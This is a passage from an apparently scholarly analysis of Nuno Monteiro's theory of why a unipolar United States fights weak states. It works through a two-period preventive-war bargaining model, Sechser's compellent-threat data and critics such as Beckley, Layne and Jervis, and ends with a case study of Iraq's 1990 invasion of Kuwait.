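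Some recalcitrant states, such as Cuba and Venezuela, had no nuclear weapons programme when Monteiro wrote. He thinks that neither could have started one without inviting an American strike, and that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had already shown how the United States reacts to nuclear weapons nearby. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because the theory then fits both states that seek nuclear weapons and states too exposed to attack to try.

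Monteiro only briefly explains why a weak state refuses to concede. He writes that it will probably lose if it fights, but that conceding guarantees the outcome it doesn't want. That can't be the whole explanation, because war adds deaths, destruction and perhaps the end of the regime to whatever the weak state would have conceded. If both governments expect a war to do them serious harm, there should be some settlement that both prefer, and a theory of preventive war has to explain why they fail to reach it.

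### The commitment problem

The usual answer is a commitment problem, which James Fearon set out in a 1995 article that Monteiro relies on. A bargain reflects how strong each side is when they make it. If one side will be stronger next year, it will then have the means and the motive to reopen the bargain, so the other side has little reason to trust its promise not to and may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage.

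A model with two periods shows when this happens. A dominant state and a weak state dispute something worth V in each period, perhaps a border region or a say in regional affairs. Both give the second period a weight of δ, so that δ = 1 means they care about it as much as the first. The dominant state would win a war now with probability p1. If it waits, the weak state arms and the probability falls to p2. War costs the dominant state cD and the weak state cW, and whoever wins in the first period keeps the prize in both. The dominant state attacks if

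p1·V(1 + δ) − cD > V + δ(p2·V + cW)

The left side is what the dominant state expects from fighting now, and the right side is the most it can get by waiting. In the first period, the weak state can offer at most the entire prize, V. In the second period, the weak state has its weapons and will accept only a division at least as good for it as war. The dominant state can then get at most p2·V, which is what it would win on average by fighting, plus cW, the amount the weak state saves by not fighting.

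Suppose V = 100, δ = 1 and p1 = 0.95. If arming cuts the dominant state's chance of winning to 0.5, the left side is 190 − cD and the right side is 150 + cW, so war follows whenever the two states' costs total less than 40. If arming cuts the chance only to 0.85, war follows only when those costs total less than 5. A weak state can therefore buy better air defences without much danger, but a nuclear programme could easily get it attacked.

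No bargain prevents war if, for example, cD is 10 and cW is 25. Splitting the prize 95 to 5 in both periods would give the dominant state 190 and the weak state 10. Both would prefer this to war, which gives them 180 and −15 on average. But once the weak state has armed, it could get 25 by fighting in the second period (half of 100, minus its costs), so it would no longer settle for 5. The dominant state can foresee this, and it attacks because waiting would give it at most 175, less than the 180 it expects from war.

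In the model, a superpower that lowers its own costs of fighting can end up in more wars. If its costs in this example were 25 instead of 10, the joint costs would be 50 and it would stay at peace. When better aircraft and fewer casualties reduce its costs to 10, the joint costs fall to 35 and it attacks, although the weak state is no more dangerous than before.

A large lead has a similar effect. The weaker state's arming lowers the dominant state's chance of winning by 45 percentage points in two cases, from 95 to 50 percent in the first and from 70 to 25 percent in the second. But in the second case, war follows only if joint costs are below 15, because the dominant state has a sizeable chance of losing if it fights now. This supports Monteiro's view that preponderance itself makes preventive war more tempting, even if the preponderant state wants nothing new.

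The result depends heavily on the assumption that victory settles the dispute permanently. For example, if an insurgency left the victorious dominant state with only three-fifths of the prize in the second period, the threshold in the main example would drop from 40 to 2. A government that expects a quick and lasting victory will find preventive war far more attractive than one that expects a long occupation.

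*Peaceful Uncertainty* questions another assumption, that both sides know how far power will shift. In its model, states have to estimate future shifts from their own and their opponents' past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than the standard models predict. *Hedging for Better Bets* adds an option between waiting and attacking. A declining state can contain a rising one in limited ways. A hostile riser then gains less by feigning cooperation, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. Preventive war is then rational only if the declining state knows that the riser's goals are incompatible with its own. This is reassuring about a rising state whose aims are unclear, but less so about recalcitrant minor powers, because the unipole usually believes it already knows what they want.

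### Why secrecy matters

In the model above, the weak state arms automatically if the dominant state waits. Real governments choose whether to build weapons, and they can anticipate the reaction. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from such military investments, and that this changes the prediction. When everyone can see the investment perfectly, peace prevails. A large shift would provoke a preventive attack, and Monteiro explains in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* that a state aware of this has good reason not to invest.

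In the earlier example, a weak state that arms openly can expect −15, because the dominant state attacks. If it stays unarmed and gives up the entire prize, it gets zero, which is better, so it doesn't arm. But this peace leaves it with nothing, which gives it a strong reason to arm in secret if it can.

A state that can hide its programme may hope to present the finished weapon as a fait accompli. Knowing this, its opponent may attack without conclusive evidence of a programme. In an example with the same costs of 10 and 25, an unarmed weak state would yield the whole prize in both periods, which is worth 200 to the dominant state. Waiting is worth 200 if the weak state isn't arming and 175 if it is, while attacking is worth 180. The dominant state therefore attacks once it is more than 80 percent sure that the weak state is arming. If its own costs fall from 10 to 5, it needs to be only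 more than 60 percent sure. Lower war costs therefore also reduce how sure the dominant state must be before it attacks, and more of the attacks will hit states that weren't arming.

This substantially revises the argument of the 2011 article, in which a weak state arms, is told to stop and refuses. If Debs and Monteiro are right, a weak state would rarely get that far openly. Monteiro had adjusted the argument by 2013, when the prospectus for his book described recalcitrant states developing weapons "in secret" and the unipole attacking for fear that they would. The revised version better fits the 2003 invasion of Iraq, because Washington was convinced that Iraq would soon have nuclear weapons, and the invaders found no weapons of mass destruction.

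This view also suggests a way to prevent some of these wars. If hidden programmes are the problem, inspections that both sides trust should help, and a weak state that isn't arming should want to prove it. But inspections also show an enemy where its defences are, so a state that admits inspectors has to believe that the unipole will leave it alone afterwards.

### Small changes and bad guesses

War can also start even when there is no programme to stop. A recalcitrant state may take a strip of land, change its alignment or add slightly to its power, hoping the unipole will decide that the change isn't worth fighting over. If the unipole fights to reverse it, the result may be a war that neither side wanted when the crisis began.

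In a fait accompli, the state that moves first has an advantage, because the other side can accept the change by doing nothing but has to act, and perhaps fight, over something that looks small if it wants to undo it. In 1996, for example, Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on a disputed islet that the Greeks call Imia and the Turks call Kardak, and each warned the other to drop its claim.

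Suppose a weak government would gain 10 from a small seizure if the unipole tolerates it and lose 40 if the unipole responds with force. The seizure is worth the risk only if the chance of tolerance is above 80 percent, the point at which the expected gain and the expected loss are both 8. Now suppose the government would lose 30 by doing nothing, perhaps because sanctions or debts are ruining it. The seizure then only has to beat a loss of 30, so any chance of tolerance above 20 percent is enough.

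A unipole that puts pressure on a recalcitrant state therefore makes gambling more attractive to that state, and if the unipole is vague about what it will tolerate, the state can still hope to succeed. Clear warnings should help, but no government can announce its response to every possible change, and a precise limit can encourage states to try anything just short of it.

Thomas Schelling called the gradual version "salami tactics", because each slice is too thin to be worth a fight. Suppose the unipole loses 10 from each slice and would lose 15 by reversing one. It would let any single slice go. But five slices would mean a loss of 50, so reversing the first may be sensible if that prevents the rest. The weak state can't tell whether the unipole is thinking about the slice or the precedent. The unipole may not have decided either, which Monteiro believes was true of Washington in August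 1990.

The article doesn't provide the evidence this part of the theory needs. Monteiro's examples are Iraq's seizure of Kuwait and Kosovo, both of which ended in war. He doesn't try to count the small revisions that the unipole ignored, so we can't tell how dangerous such revisions are. Kuwait is also an awkward example of a small revision, since Iraq took the whole country.

### Why a weak state refuses to back down

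In both kinds of crisis, the unipole can usually make a demand before it attacks, and the weak state can still give way. Political scientists distinguish deterrent threats, which aim to prevent a change, from compellent threats, which aim to bring one about. Even a unipole that defends the status quo needs compellent threats once a weak state has started a weapons programme or sent troops across a border, because it then has to demand that the weak state stop or leave.

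Sechser (2011) collected 210 threats in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*. He included a case only if one state explicitly demanded that another change something material and backed the demand with a threat of force. Both the American demand that Iraq leave Kuwait and NATO's threat against Serbia in 1998–99 qualify. He counted a threat as successful only if the target complied in full.

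| Threats | Number | Target complied in full |
|---|---|---|
| All | 210 | 41.4% |
| Challenger had the larger military budget | 163 | 36.2% |
| Challenger did not have the larger military budget | 47 | 59.6% |
| Nuclear challenger, non-nuclear target | 33 | 18.2% |
| No such nuclear advantage | 177 | 45.8% |
| Challenger also made a show of force | 162 | 50.0% |
| No show of force | 48 | 12.5% |

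In Sechser's data, challengers with bigger budgets succeeded less often, and those with a nuclear advantage succeeded in only six of 33 attempts. Three of those six successes were American threats in the 1990s, against Haiti, Yugoslavia and Iraq, so the unipole's demands did sometimes work.

These comparisons don't control for other differences between the cases, and they probably exaggerate the disadvantage of being strong. A powerful state can ask for a whole province where a weaker one would ask for a few villages, and larger demands are harder to accept. Governments that are ready to yield to a superpower may also do so before it issues an explicit threat, in which case the stubborn ones would be over-represented. A few campaigns, above all Japan's against China in the 1930s, strongly influence the results. Only the last twelve of the 84 years were unipolar. Sechser notes that a more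 sophisticated study by Beardsley and Asal found that states with nuclear superiority win crises more often. His figures show that weaker states often refuse much stronger ones, but not that strength causes defiance.

A year earlier, Sechser (2010) had offered an explanation for why compellent threats so often fail, even though states usually make them against considerably weaker opponents. *Goliath's Curse* adds reputation to a standard model of crisis bargaining. A target that gives in loses the thing demanded and also acquires a reputation for giving in, which may bring further demands. Suppose that a border district is worth 10 to the target, but that surrendering it would invite later demands worth another 30. The target will fight if it expects to lose less than 40 in a war.

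The challenger could solve this by asking for less or by offering something in return. Sechser argues that strong challengers are more likely to underestimate how much a target values its reputation, so they offer too little compensation. A challenger that considers only the district's value of 10 will not understand why its much weaker opponent chooses war.

His case is the Soviet Union's dispute with Finland in 1939, which ended in the Winter War. The Soviet Union also threatened Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia that year. They gave in, and by the following summer had lost their independence. Finland fought and lost territory, but it survived as a state. The Finns had good reason to fear what would follow a concession, though the comparison doesn't prove that fighting was wiser, since Finland differed from the Baltic states in many ways.

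Reputation with the unipole matters especially because the unipole may make another demand, and the target has no rival great power to turn to. A related reason for refusing is that the target may not believe the promise contained in the threat, that it won't be attacked if it complies. Most scholars have studied whether the target believes the threat itself. *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* focuses on the promise and argues that even severe and credible threats can fail if the target doesn't believe that promise.

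Matthew Cebul, Allan Dafoe and Monteiro make a similar argument about the American record. If power and a reputation for resolve were enough, American threats should work well. Yet Robert Art and Patrick Cronin surveyed fifteen prominent cases and found no complete successes and more failures than qualified successes. Sechser must use a different standard, since he records full compliance with three American threats in the 1990s. Overwhelming power makes the unipole's threat easy to believe, but it also leaves nobody able to stop the unipole from breaking its promise.

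This adds a second commitment problem to the one in the model, where the weak state can't convincingly promise to stay weak. The unipole also can't convincingly promise to leave that state alone if it does stay weak. Solving only one of these problems may not prevent war. Even if inspectors established that a country had no weapons, its government might still fear that disarming had made it easier to overthrow.

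### What one war does to the next

Monteiro expects each war with a recalcitrant state to make further trouble more likely, because other recalcitrant states see what happens to a government that can't deter the unipole and try harder to arm. But a government that watches another fall may instead decide to give up its weapons. Which reaction is stronger depends on whether the government believes that disarming would save it.

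The war also gives other weak states a safer moment to build a weapon if the unipole can't easily fight elsewhere at the same time. Suppose that a war in one region lowers the unipole's chance of winning in another from 95 to 80 percent, while a weak state's arming would still reduce that chance to 50. In the model, the unipole would now attack only if joint costs were below 10, compared with 40 when it wasn't already at war.

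Other states can also fight each other more easily, because the unipole has less attention and fewer forces to spare for keeping them apart. Monteiro's example is the Kargil War of 1999, which he describes as the only war between major powers in the unipolar period up to 2011. In May that year, while NATO was bombing Yugoslavia, India discovered Pakistani forces on its side of the Line of Control in Kashmir. On 4 July, after the NATO bombing had ended, President Clinton demanded that Pakistan withdraw, and the fighting then ended.

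The case is weak evidence for the theory, although the timing fits. Monteiro acknowledges that Pakistan had planned such an operation years earlier, and he leaves open whether the overlap with Kosovo was a coincidence. The air campaign against Yugoslavia also can't have reduced America's ability to deal with Pakistan by much, since Clinton responded with a demand rather than troops. A long occupation, such as the occupation of Iraq, would test the argument better.

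### Self-defeating but affordable

Monteiro argued in 2011 that dominance is self-defeating because, when recalcitrant states arm, the unipole must either fight them, which leads to repeated wars, or let them succeed, which increases the number of states it can't coerce. He cites Robert Jervis's suggestion that unipolarity may contain "the seeds if not of its own destruction, then at least of its modification". The world might still have one great power by most measures, but that power could safely threaten fewer states.

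He later recommended defensive accommodation, which keeps the military strategy that produces these wars, but he judged it by a different standard. In the article he objected that a dominant unipole can't turn its power into results peacefully, while in the book he is more concerned with how long the unipole can stay on top. He had already accepted in the article that a unipole might fight often and still keep its position.

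The two conclusions are compatible, but the recommendation has a problem. In the model, low costs make preventive war attractive to the unipole, and they are also Monteiro's reason for thinking it can sustain the strategy. The lower the expected cost of each war, the more wars the strategy will produce, so the total cost may still be high.

Governments also decide based on the costs they expect, and one bad forecast can lead to very high costs under a strategy that looks acceptable in most years. The forecast covers only the unipole's costs. Monteiro does not include the losses of the weak state's population among the factors he says should guide the choice.

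In both 2011 and 2013, he advised that unparalleled power requires unequalled self-restraint. That advice is easier to follow with China than with a recalcitrant minor power. The unipole can reassure China by accepting its economic growth, because China already has the weapons that keep it safe. Defensive accommodation offers a government without such weapons only the unipole's promise that it will be safe, and requires the unipole to stop that government from getting a better guarantee.

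## The view that the wars have other causes

Monteiro could be right that the United States kept fighting weak states after 1989 but wrong about why. His explanation requires that the superpower has no rival great power and is defending the status quo. Some critics think the same quarrels would lead to war even in a world with two or five great powers. Others think Washington chose to fight wars it could have declined. An older explanation is that the wars result from the content of the order the superpower defends.

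### The same quarrel in any system

Michael Beckley, in the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, argues that the commitment problems Monteiro describes are "primarily dyadic, rather than systemic", meaning that they arise between a strong state and a weak one however many other great powers exist. A weak state with a powerful enemy always has reason to want nuclear weapons, and Beckley reads the research on nuclear programmes as showing that governments seek them mainly against local threats. He also doubts that having a patron solves the problem. Only some weak states received guarantees during the Cold War, and most of those still developed nuclear weapons or considered it, because they feared their patron would abandon them.

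South Korea in the 1970s fits this description, but the case supports Monteiro's argument about as much as Beckley's. South Korea became more interested in building a nuclear bomb as the American guarantee weakened, and a government with no patron should be even more eager to arm than one that doubts its patron.

Beckley also argues that a strong state has less at stake in disputes with weak states when it has no great-power rivals. When there are several great powers, he writes, there are no peripheries, because events anywhere may affect the contest between them. A small state's defiance can then damage a great power's prestige and credibility, which makes the small state a logical target. Both Cold War superpowers routinely clashed with minor powers. A unipole can attack more easily but has less reason to, because it faces no such contest. Its promise to leave a weak state alone may therefore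 be easier to believe.

Monteiro agrees that commitment problems exist in every system, but argues that the weak state's lack of a patron makes both sides' promises harder to believe. The weak state has more to gain from a nuclear weapon, and the unipole can expect to lose less by attacking.

The lower stakes that Beckley describes make the dominant state less likely to attack, while the lower costs that Monteiro describes make it more likely to. The model in the previous section can be used to compare these effects. In its main example, the prize was worth 100, the weak state would lose 25 in a war, and the dominant state attacked if its own costs were below 15. Suppose the dominant state now values the prize at only 50, while the weak state values it as much as before. The dominant state then attacks only if its costs are below 7.5. If losing its rival also cut its costs from 20 to 10,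 it would not attack either before or after the loss. If its costs fell from 20 to 5, it would attack after the loss but not before. In this model, then, unipolarity makes preventive war more likely only if it reduces the costs of war by a larger proportion than the stakes.

That condition is probably easiest to meet when the dispute is about nuclear weapons. A hostile state with a nuclear bomb would threaten American forces and allies whether or not the Soviet Union existed, but who governed Angola mattered much less to Washington once Moscow stopped competing there.

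The Cold War record gives Beckley some support. North Korea and North Vietnam both had Soviet and Chinese backing, and the United States fought them anyway. But their backers limited how far the United States went, which helped both governments survive. In late 1950, Chinese troops stopped an advance that was close to destroying the North Korean government, and fear of another Chinese intervention was one reason American leaders never invaded North Vietnam.

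Monteiro made some concessions in the roundtable. He wrote that the struggle over nuclear programmes accounts for one major conflict, the Iraq War of 2003, and that comparing how often different systems produce wars, as his article had done, is futile because wars are so rare. The more modest claim is that having no patron creates a particular route to war. Beckley's evidence that similar wars occurred in other systems doesn't refute this claim, but it makes the route look less distinctive.

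### Wars that Washington could have declined

Wohlforth argues that unipolarity allowed the American interventions after 1991 but did not require them, because governments can learn from failure. He also made this argument with Brooks and Ikenberry. He adds Korea to their example of Vietnam and notes that Washington turned to proxy wars and covert operations instead. Monteiro was more pessimistic and wrote that the conflict would continue "as long as U.S. power remains preponderant".

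The lesson of Korea didn't last long. American combat troops were fighting in Vietnam twelve years after the armistice. Proxy wars also kill Americans less often than they kill other people, so a government can learn to avoid its own casualties without the world becoming more peaceful.

In *Sell unipolarity?*, Legro criticizes the study of polarity, the number of great powers in a system, more broadly. He thinks scholars are captivated by a simple idea, that polarity confines states as an invisible fence confines dogs wearing electronic collars. This is a little unfair to Monteiro, who says he wanted to bring choice back into theories that had ignored it. Monteiro and Wohlforth disagree about how much choice the unipole still has once it decides to defend the status quo.

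Christopher Layne thinks that power itself distorts a state's decisions about war. In the roundtable, he describes a "unipole's temptation", in which a state that knows it is far stronger than everyone else, and that no great power can restrain it, is easily lured into wars abroad, especially when it expects to lose little. He lists American interventions in Panama, Somalia, Haiti, Bosnia and Kosovo, among others, and says that of these five only Panama had ever counted as a vital American interest.

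Layne also thinks the unipole fights for its reputation. Its allies may doubt that it would defend them, and he says American strategists believe that fighting in places of little value makes its promise to protect them more credible. A victory over a small state can also warn larger ones. He quotes Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, who said in 2005 that any country thinking of making mischief had "a very recent, vivid example" of American power in Afghanistan and Iraq.

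Monteiro objects that if preponderance leads to war by its "very nature", it can't explain why a unipole fights at some times and not at others. He adds that no state wants to fight, because war destroys resources that the winner could have gained in a settlement. The unipole wants concessions, and he thinks war comes when weak states refuse them for fear of further demands, as Sechser argued.

This last reply doesn't fully answer Layne. A unipole that wants others to see it win may gain little from a quiet concession. In the earlier example, war costs the two sides 10 and 25. If a public victory were worth more than 35 to the unipole, no division of the prize would satisfy both sides, even if the weak state never armed. The weak state could then comply and still end up at war. That case seems extreme, since a public surrender would also impress an audience. But we should expect a unipole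 seeking a demonstration to reject offers that meet its stated demands, or to keep adding new ones. The temptation Layne describes isn't entirely constant either, because it should weaken when war looks costly.

In the same roundtable, Jeffrey Taliaferro questions whether Monteiro's theory explains why the United States invaded Iraq rather than Iran. By Monteiro's dating, the United States went on the offensive in the Middle East in 2001 and then invaded Iraq. Yet the threat from Iraq's weapons programmes had shrunk after the 1991 war and six years of intrusive United Nations inspections. Iraq was declining, while Iran was growing stronger and had an active nuclear programme, which American intelligence knew about in the late 1990s. If Washington wanted to stop a rising enemy, Iran looked like the more obvious target. Taliaferro concludes that the explanation has to include what was happening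 inside the American government.

Monteiro argues that the attacks of 11 September 2001 made American leaders less willing to tolerate uncertainty about Iraqi weapons, so merely defending the status quo seemed more dangerous. Going on the offensive was also unlikely to provoke another state into becoming a great power, because no state in the Middle East had the economy to do so. This explains the timing of the Iraq war reasonably well, but it explains the choice of Iraq less well, because less tolerance for uncertainty should have made Iran more alarming too. Iraq was weaker and presumably easier to invade. Debs and Monteiro's model can account for that, since a government needs less certainty to attack when it expects an easier war, but Layne's temptation would also explain the choice of Iraq, without any calculation about weapons.

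In *The Remaking of a Unipolar World*, Jervis (2006) writes that George W. Bush had no deeply rooted views on foreign policy before the September 11 attacks, but within days of them had committed himself to preventive action and spreading democracy. Jervis attributes part of this to Bush's religious conviction and his attraction to grand gestures. Dick Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld had very different personalities but helped shape the same policy, so Jervis also points to an American tradition of expecting other societies to become liberal democracies once their oppressors are gone. Yordan (2006) also adds domestic causes to a structural theory to explain why the United States abandoned a strategy that had mostly preserved the status quo.

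Taliaferro also asks why so few weak states defy the unipole if all of them lack a nuclear deterrent. Monteiro concedes that he has no full theory of which ones will defy it. He defends leaving out ideology by arguing that a simpler theory is easier to prove wrong.

His complaint about Layne applies here too. In 2011, more than 180 states had neither nuclear weapons nor a rival great power to turn to, and the four wars on his list were against only three of them. A condition that nearly every state shares can't explain why those three went to war. It may still explain why their quarrels with Washington, whatever caused them, were more likely to end in war.

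### Whose status quo?

The British historian E. H. Carr had a different explanation for why some states resist. In *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939), he examined the failure of the settlement after the First World War and attacked the idea that all states have the same interest in peace. According to The National Interest's *E.H. Carr*, one fallacy he identified was the belief that whatever seemed right to satisfied powers, such as the war's victors, would seem right to others. Times Higher Education's *The Canon* (2009) recalls his explanation of why the dissatisfied states saw little "harmony of interests" with the victors. Many Germans thought Britain and France were defending the Treaty of Versailles, even though the two countries could think they were defending peace.

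Carr therefore considered methods of peaceful change the fundamental problem of international politics. He began his chapter on the subject, reprinted as Carr (2016), *Peaceful Change*, with Edmund Burke's remark that a state with no means of change lacks "the means of its own conservation". Citizens who dislike a law can campaign to have their legislature amend it, but a government that dislikes a border has to negotiate with its neighbour. The neighbour might once have made concessions for fear of war, but it has little reason to make any if a superpower guarantees the border. Unless the superpower provides another way to change borders, the dissatisfied government must either accept its position or test the guarantee.

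This explains well how a policy that seeks no gains can still provoke resistance. But Carr's best-known example of peaceful change was the Munich Agreement of 1938, which gave Germany part of Czechoslovakia. He described it in the first edition as the nearest recent approach to peaceful change. German troops occupied Prague within six months, and Carr removed the passage from the 1946 edition. Concessions can satisfy a state with a limited grievance, but an enforcer can't always tell which states' grievances are limited.

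In his 1994 article *Bandwagoning for Profit*, Randall Schweller argued that other realists had concentrated too much on states that want to protect what they have. In his account, revisionist states value what they covet more than what they possess, and may join a stronger side for a share of the gains. A reliable patron or a promise of safety wouldn't satisfy such a state. Layne makes the related argument that great powers compete for status even when their survival isn't in danger, as Germany did when it built a battle fleet before 1914.

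Monteiro doesn't want to build such ambitions into his theory. He argues in his reply that if a theory assumes states want more than they have, its conclusion that they come into conflict is fairly trivial. It is more informative to show how states that want only safety can end up fighting. He was writing about great powers, but the same reasoning applies to weak ones. This is a sensible way to choose a theory's starting point, but it can't establish whether Saddam Hussein or Slobodan Milošević actually wanted only safety.

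The enforcer may be dissatisfied too. Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2009), in *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences*, note that research on dominant states had almost always assumed the leader was content and looked for discontent only among weaker states. They write that an article by Jervis in the same journal issue shows this assumption no longer holds. A unipole has no equal to stop it from seeking more. As its relative power grows, so do its interests and fears, and people who like their present situation tend to worry more about the future. Jervis concludes that a unipole may seek to expand further rather than maintain the system.

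In his 2006 article, Jervis describes how defence can lead to expansion. Once a dominant state has brought order to its own sphere, it feels threatened by whatever lies outside. It can push the frontier outwards, but then it has a new frontier to worry about. He cites Rome, which never established stable frontiers, and the British Empire, which expanded further than it originally intended in Africa and Asia, partly because it struggled to establish local order. He sees the American frontier as ideological, so any important state that isn't a democracy can look like a danger.

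Jervis also argues that such a state can't accept a legal system that treats all states alike if it claims the right to attack preventively and denies that right to everyone else. He uses this to explain the Bush administration's rejection of the International Criminal Court. Being asked to follow rules that the enforcer exempts itself from gives a weak state a separate grievance. According to Ikenberry and colleagues, Jervis expects less powerful states to see the unipole's services to the world as a hypocritical cover for its own interests.

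Monteiro can answer that much of this is offensive dominance, which his theory already covers. He argues that a unipole goes on the offensive when the benefits exceed the costs of conflict and competition. But his claim that even a defensive unipole ends up at war depends on being able to tell defence from offence. If fear regularly turns defence into offence, there may be few purely defensive wars to study.

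The record is somewhat more encouraging. Jervis himself considers American policy between the end of the Cold War and September 2001 conservative, including the interventions over Kuwait and Serbia. By his account, a unipole could preserve the status quo for a decade despite its incentives to change it. Discontent with the order also doesn't always lead to confrontation. An article in Russia in Global Affairs observes that rising non-Western powers asked for more influence and complained about one state's dominance but did not push back significantly. This fits Carr fairly well, since these states could hope to gain influence through growth and negotiation.

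### What to look for in the cases

A war can have several causes, but these explanations predict different things about what each government said and did before the fighting. The table lists the predictions that best distinguish them.

| Main cause | The weak state's lack of a patron | What the weak state wanted | The enforcer's demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unipolarity (Monteiro) | A new danger that changed its plans | Mainly survival | War can follow even if they only restore the earlier position or stop arming |
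| A strong enemy (Beckley) | Little change, since it already distrusted patrons | Mainly survival, against that enemy | Similar to demands on weak states during the Cold War |
| Choices in Washington (Wohlforth, Layne, Taliaferro) | Gave Washington more freedom to attack | Survival or gains | Depend on the leaders in office and recent experience, and may grow after compliance |
| The content of the order (Carr, Jervis) | Less important than its grievance | A change in the order itself | Often exceed restoration, or restore terms that it had no lawful way to change |

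Evidence about patrons can distinguish Monteiro's explanation from Beckley's. If Monteiro is right, a weak government's plans should have changed as Soviet protection disappeared. It might have armed faster, or seized something before its position got worse. If it had pursued the same plans in the same way during the Cold War, Beckley's explanation is better. Statements from before the war are better evidence than later ones, because officials who have lost a war have a reason to blame the absence of a protector.

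A government's motives are harder to establish, but fear and ambition should lead to different behaviour. A government that fears for its survival should be interested in a believable promise of safety, even if its borders stay the same. One that wants territory should reject that offer and try to take the land when it thinks the enforcer is distracted. Carr's explanation also requires evidence that the government had a grievance it couldn't settle by negotiation, whereas ambition alone would fit Schweller's better.

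The unipole's demands matter most for the claim about defensive dominance. If it demands only a return to the status quo and war still follows, the case supports Monteiro's view that defence itself can lead to war. If it also demands a new government, new basing rights or a different political status for a province, the war is better evidence about offence. If it attacks after the weak state has met its demands, the case supports Layne's explanation. And if one administration declines a war that another fights in much the same circumstances, Wohlforth is probably right that the unipole had a choice.

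The test of demands requires researchers to choose a date for the status quo before they look at what the unipole asked for. Otherwise, the unipole could change an arrangement one year and describe its next war as a defence of the new arrangement.

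## Iraq and Kuwait, 1990–91: did Baghdad misjudge what would be tolerated?

Of the wars on Monteiro's list, the Gulf War looks most like plain enforcement of the status quo, and the date of that status quo is easy to choose. On 1 August 1990, Kuwait was an independent state with a border that Iraq disputed, and the United States had no treaty obliging it to defend the country. On 2 August, the Iraqi army occupied all of Kuwait. Within seven months, an American-led coalition had driven the army out and restored the border.

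Monteiro argues that Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait because he was wrongly convinced that the United States would not oppose him, and that the war was possible because Iraq no longer had a great power to protect it. Others think Saddam invaded because he feared the United States and its allies, or because he needed or wanted Kuwait's money. American forces seized many of his government's papers and recordings in 2003, so historians can now compare these explanations with what he told his advisers.

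### Debts and a quarrel over oil

Iraq emerged from its eight-year war with Iran in 1988 as the strongest state in the region, but nearly bankrupt. In *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* (2023), the historian Daniel Chardell puts Iraq's external debt at about $26 billion, plus $40–50 billion owed to Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states. Iraq earned $13.3 billion from oil in 1989, about half the prewar figure.

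In January 1990, Iraq asked the emir of Kuwait to forgive $8 billion of debt and grant it another $10 billion. He refused. A month later, Saddam reportedly told Arab leaders that he needed $30 billion from the Gulf states and would know how to take it if they didn't give it to him. Meanwhile, Kuwait was pumping more than its OPEC quota, which pushed the oil price down. Kuwait had commercial reasons to want cheap oil. According to History News Network's *30 Years Later*, Kuwait owned three refineries and 6,500 service stations in Europe, while Iraq depended entirely on selling crude.

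In July, Foreign Minister Tariq Aziz accused Kuwait of stealing $2.4 billion worth of oil from the Rumaila field, which straddles the border, and called Kuwait's behaviour equivalent to military aggression. By then Saddam's government had two plans. Under Plan A, the army would take the islands of Warba and Bubiyan and a strip of land no more than 30–50 kilometres deep, while under Plan B it would take all of Kuwait. Chardell writes that Plan A was the more likely choice until late July.

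### The Glaspie meeting

On 25 July, with Iraqi troops massing near the border, Saddam summoned the American ambassador, April Glaspie, at short notice. She told him that the United States took no position on his border dispute with Kuwait. After the invasion, Iraq released what it called a transcript of the meeting. The New York Times published parts of it in September as *Excerpts From Iraqi Document on Meeting with U.S. Envoy* (1990), and the State Department declined at the time to comment on its accuracy. Many people concluded that Glaspie had given Saddam a "green light". *Saddam Hussein and the US Origins of the First Gulf War* quotes one of them, Edward Mortimer, who wrote in November 1990 that Saddam had probably expected nothing worse than verbal condemnation.

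Glaspie told a Senate committee in March 1991 that the Iraqi text was a fabrication (*Glaspie Says She Warned Hussein on Kuwait Issue*, Los Angeles Times). She testified that she had insisted on a non-violent settlement, and a fellow diplomat interviewed by ADST (2017), an American oral-history association, believed her. Her cable to Washington partly supports her, since it shows that she pressed Saddam about the troops on the border (Cole, 2011, *Glaspie Memo Vindicates Her, Shows Saddam's Thinking*). But she titled it "Saddam's Message of Friendship to President Bush" and wrote that his wish for a peaceful settlement was "surely sincere". The chairman of the Senate committee thought her cables contradicted her testimony (Los Angeles Times, 1991). Bush's message to Saddam of 28 July was no blunter. It warned against using force but did not refer directly to Kuwait (Frantz and Jehl, 1992).

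The American warnings were weak, but that doesn't show that Saddam relied on their weakness. "No position" wasn't new to him. Glaspie had said the same to an Iraqi official at least twice in the previous week, and the State Department had said it to Iraq's ambassador. The United States had also sent two refuelling aircraft to the United Arab Emirates on 24 July and put warships to sea for a rare exercise with Gulf states, according to a declassified chronology on GulfLINK (1996). In the summary of Glaspie's cable that the World Socialist Web Site (2011) reproduced, Saddam complained that the manoeuvres would encourage Kuwait and the Emirates to ignore diplomacy, which suggests he didn't think he had American permission.

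Glaspie's deputy, Joseph Wilson, recalls in ADST's *A Bum Rap for April Glaspie* (2016) that Saddam also promised in the same conversation not to act while negotiations continued. Those talks failed in the Saudi city of Jeddah, and Iraq's delegation returned to Baghdad late on 1 August. Chardell places the decision to overthrow the Kuwaiti monarchy at a meeting just before midnight, about two hours before Iraqi tanks crossed the border. No army could prepare an invasion of that size in two hours, so the meeting must have confirmed a plan that was already under way.

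### Fear of a single superpower

Chardell thinks the invasion had more to do with the end of the Cold War than with oil. In December 1989, Saddam called home his ambassadors from the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe, China, Vietnam and Cuba to discuss how Iraq would fare once there were no longer two superpowers. They concluded that Gorbachev, having let Eastern Europe go, would hardly hesitate to sacrifice friends in the Middle East. They also feared that Washington would now control the UN Security Council.

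In a speech in Amman on 24 February 1990, Saddam said that the United States had temporarily become predominant and that Japan and Europe would restore a balance within five years. He expected Israel to start a war in the meantime, with American encouragement or tacit support. Israel had bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and in May 1990 Iraqi military intelligence warned that another strike was imminent. Other governments believed his fear was real. Israeli military intelligence later told the British ambassador that Saddam "really believed" in an American-Israeli plot.

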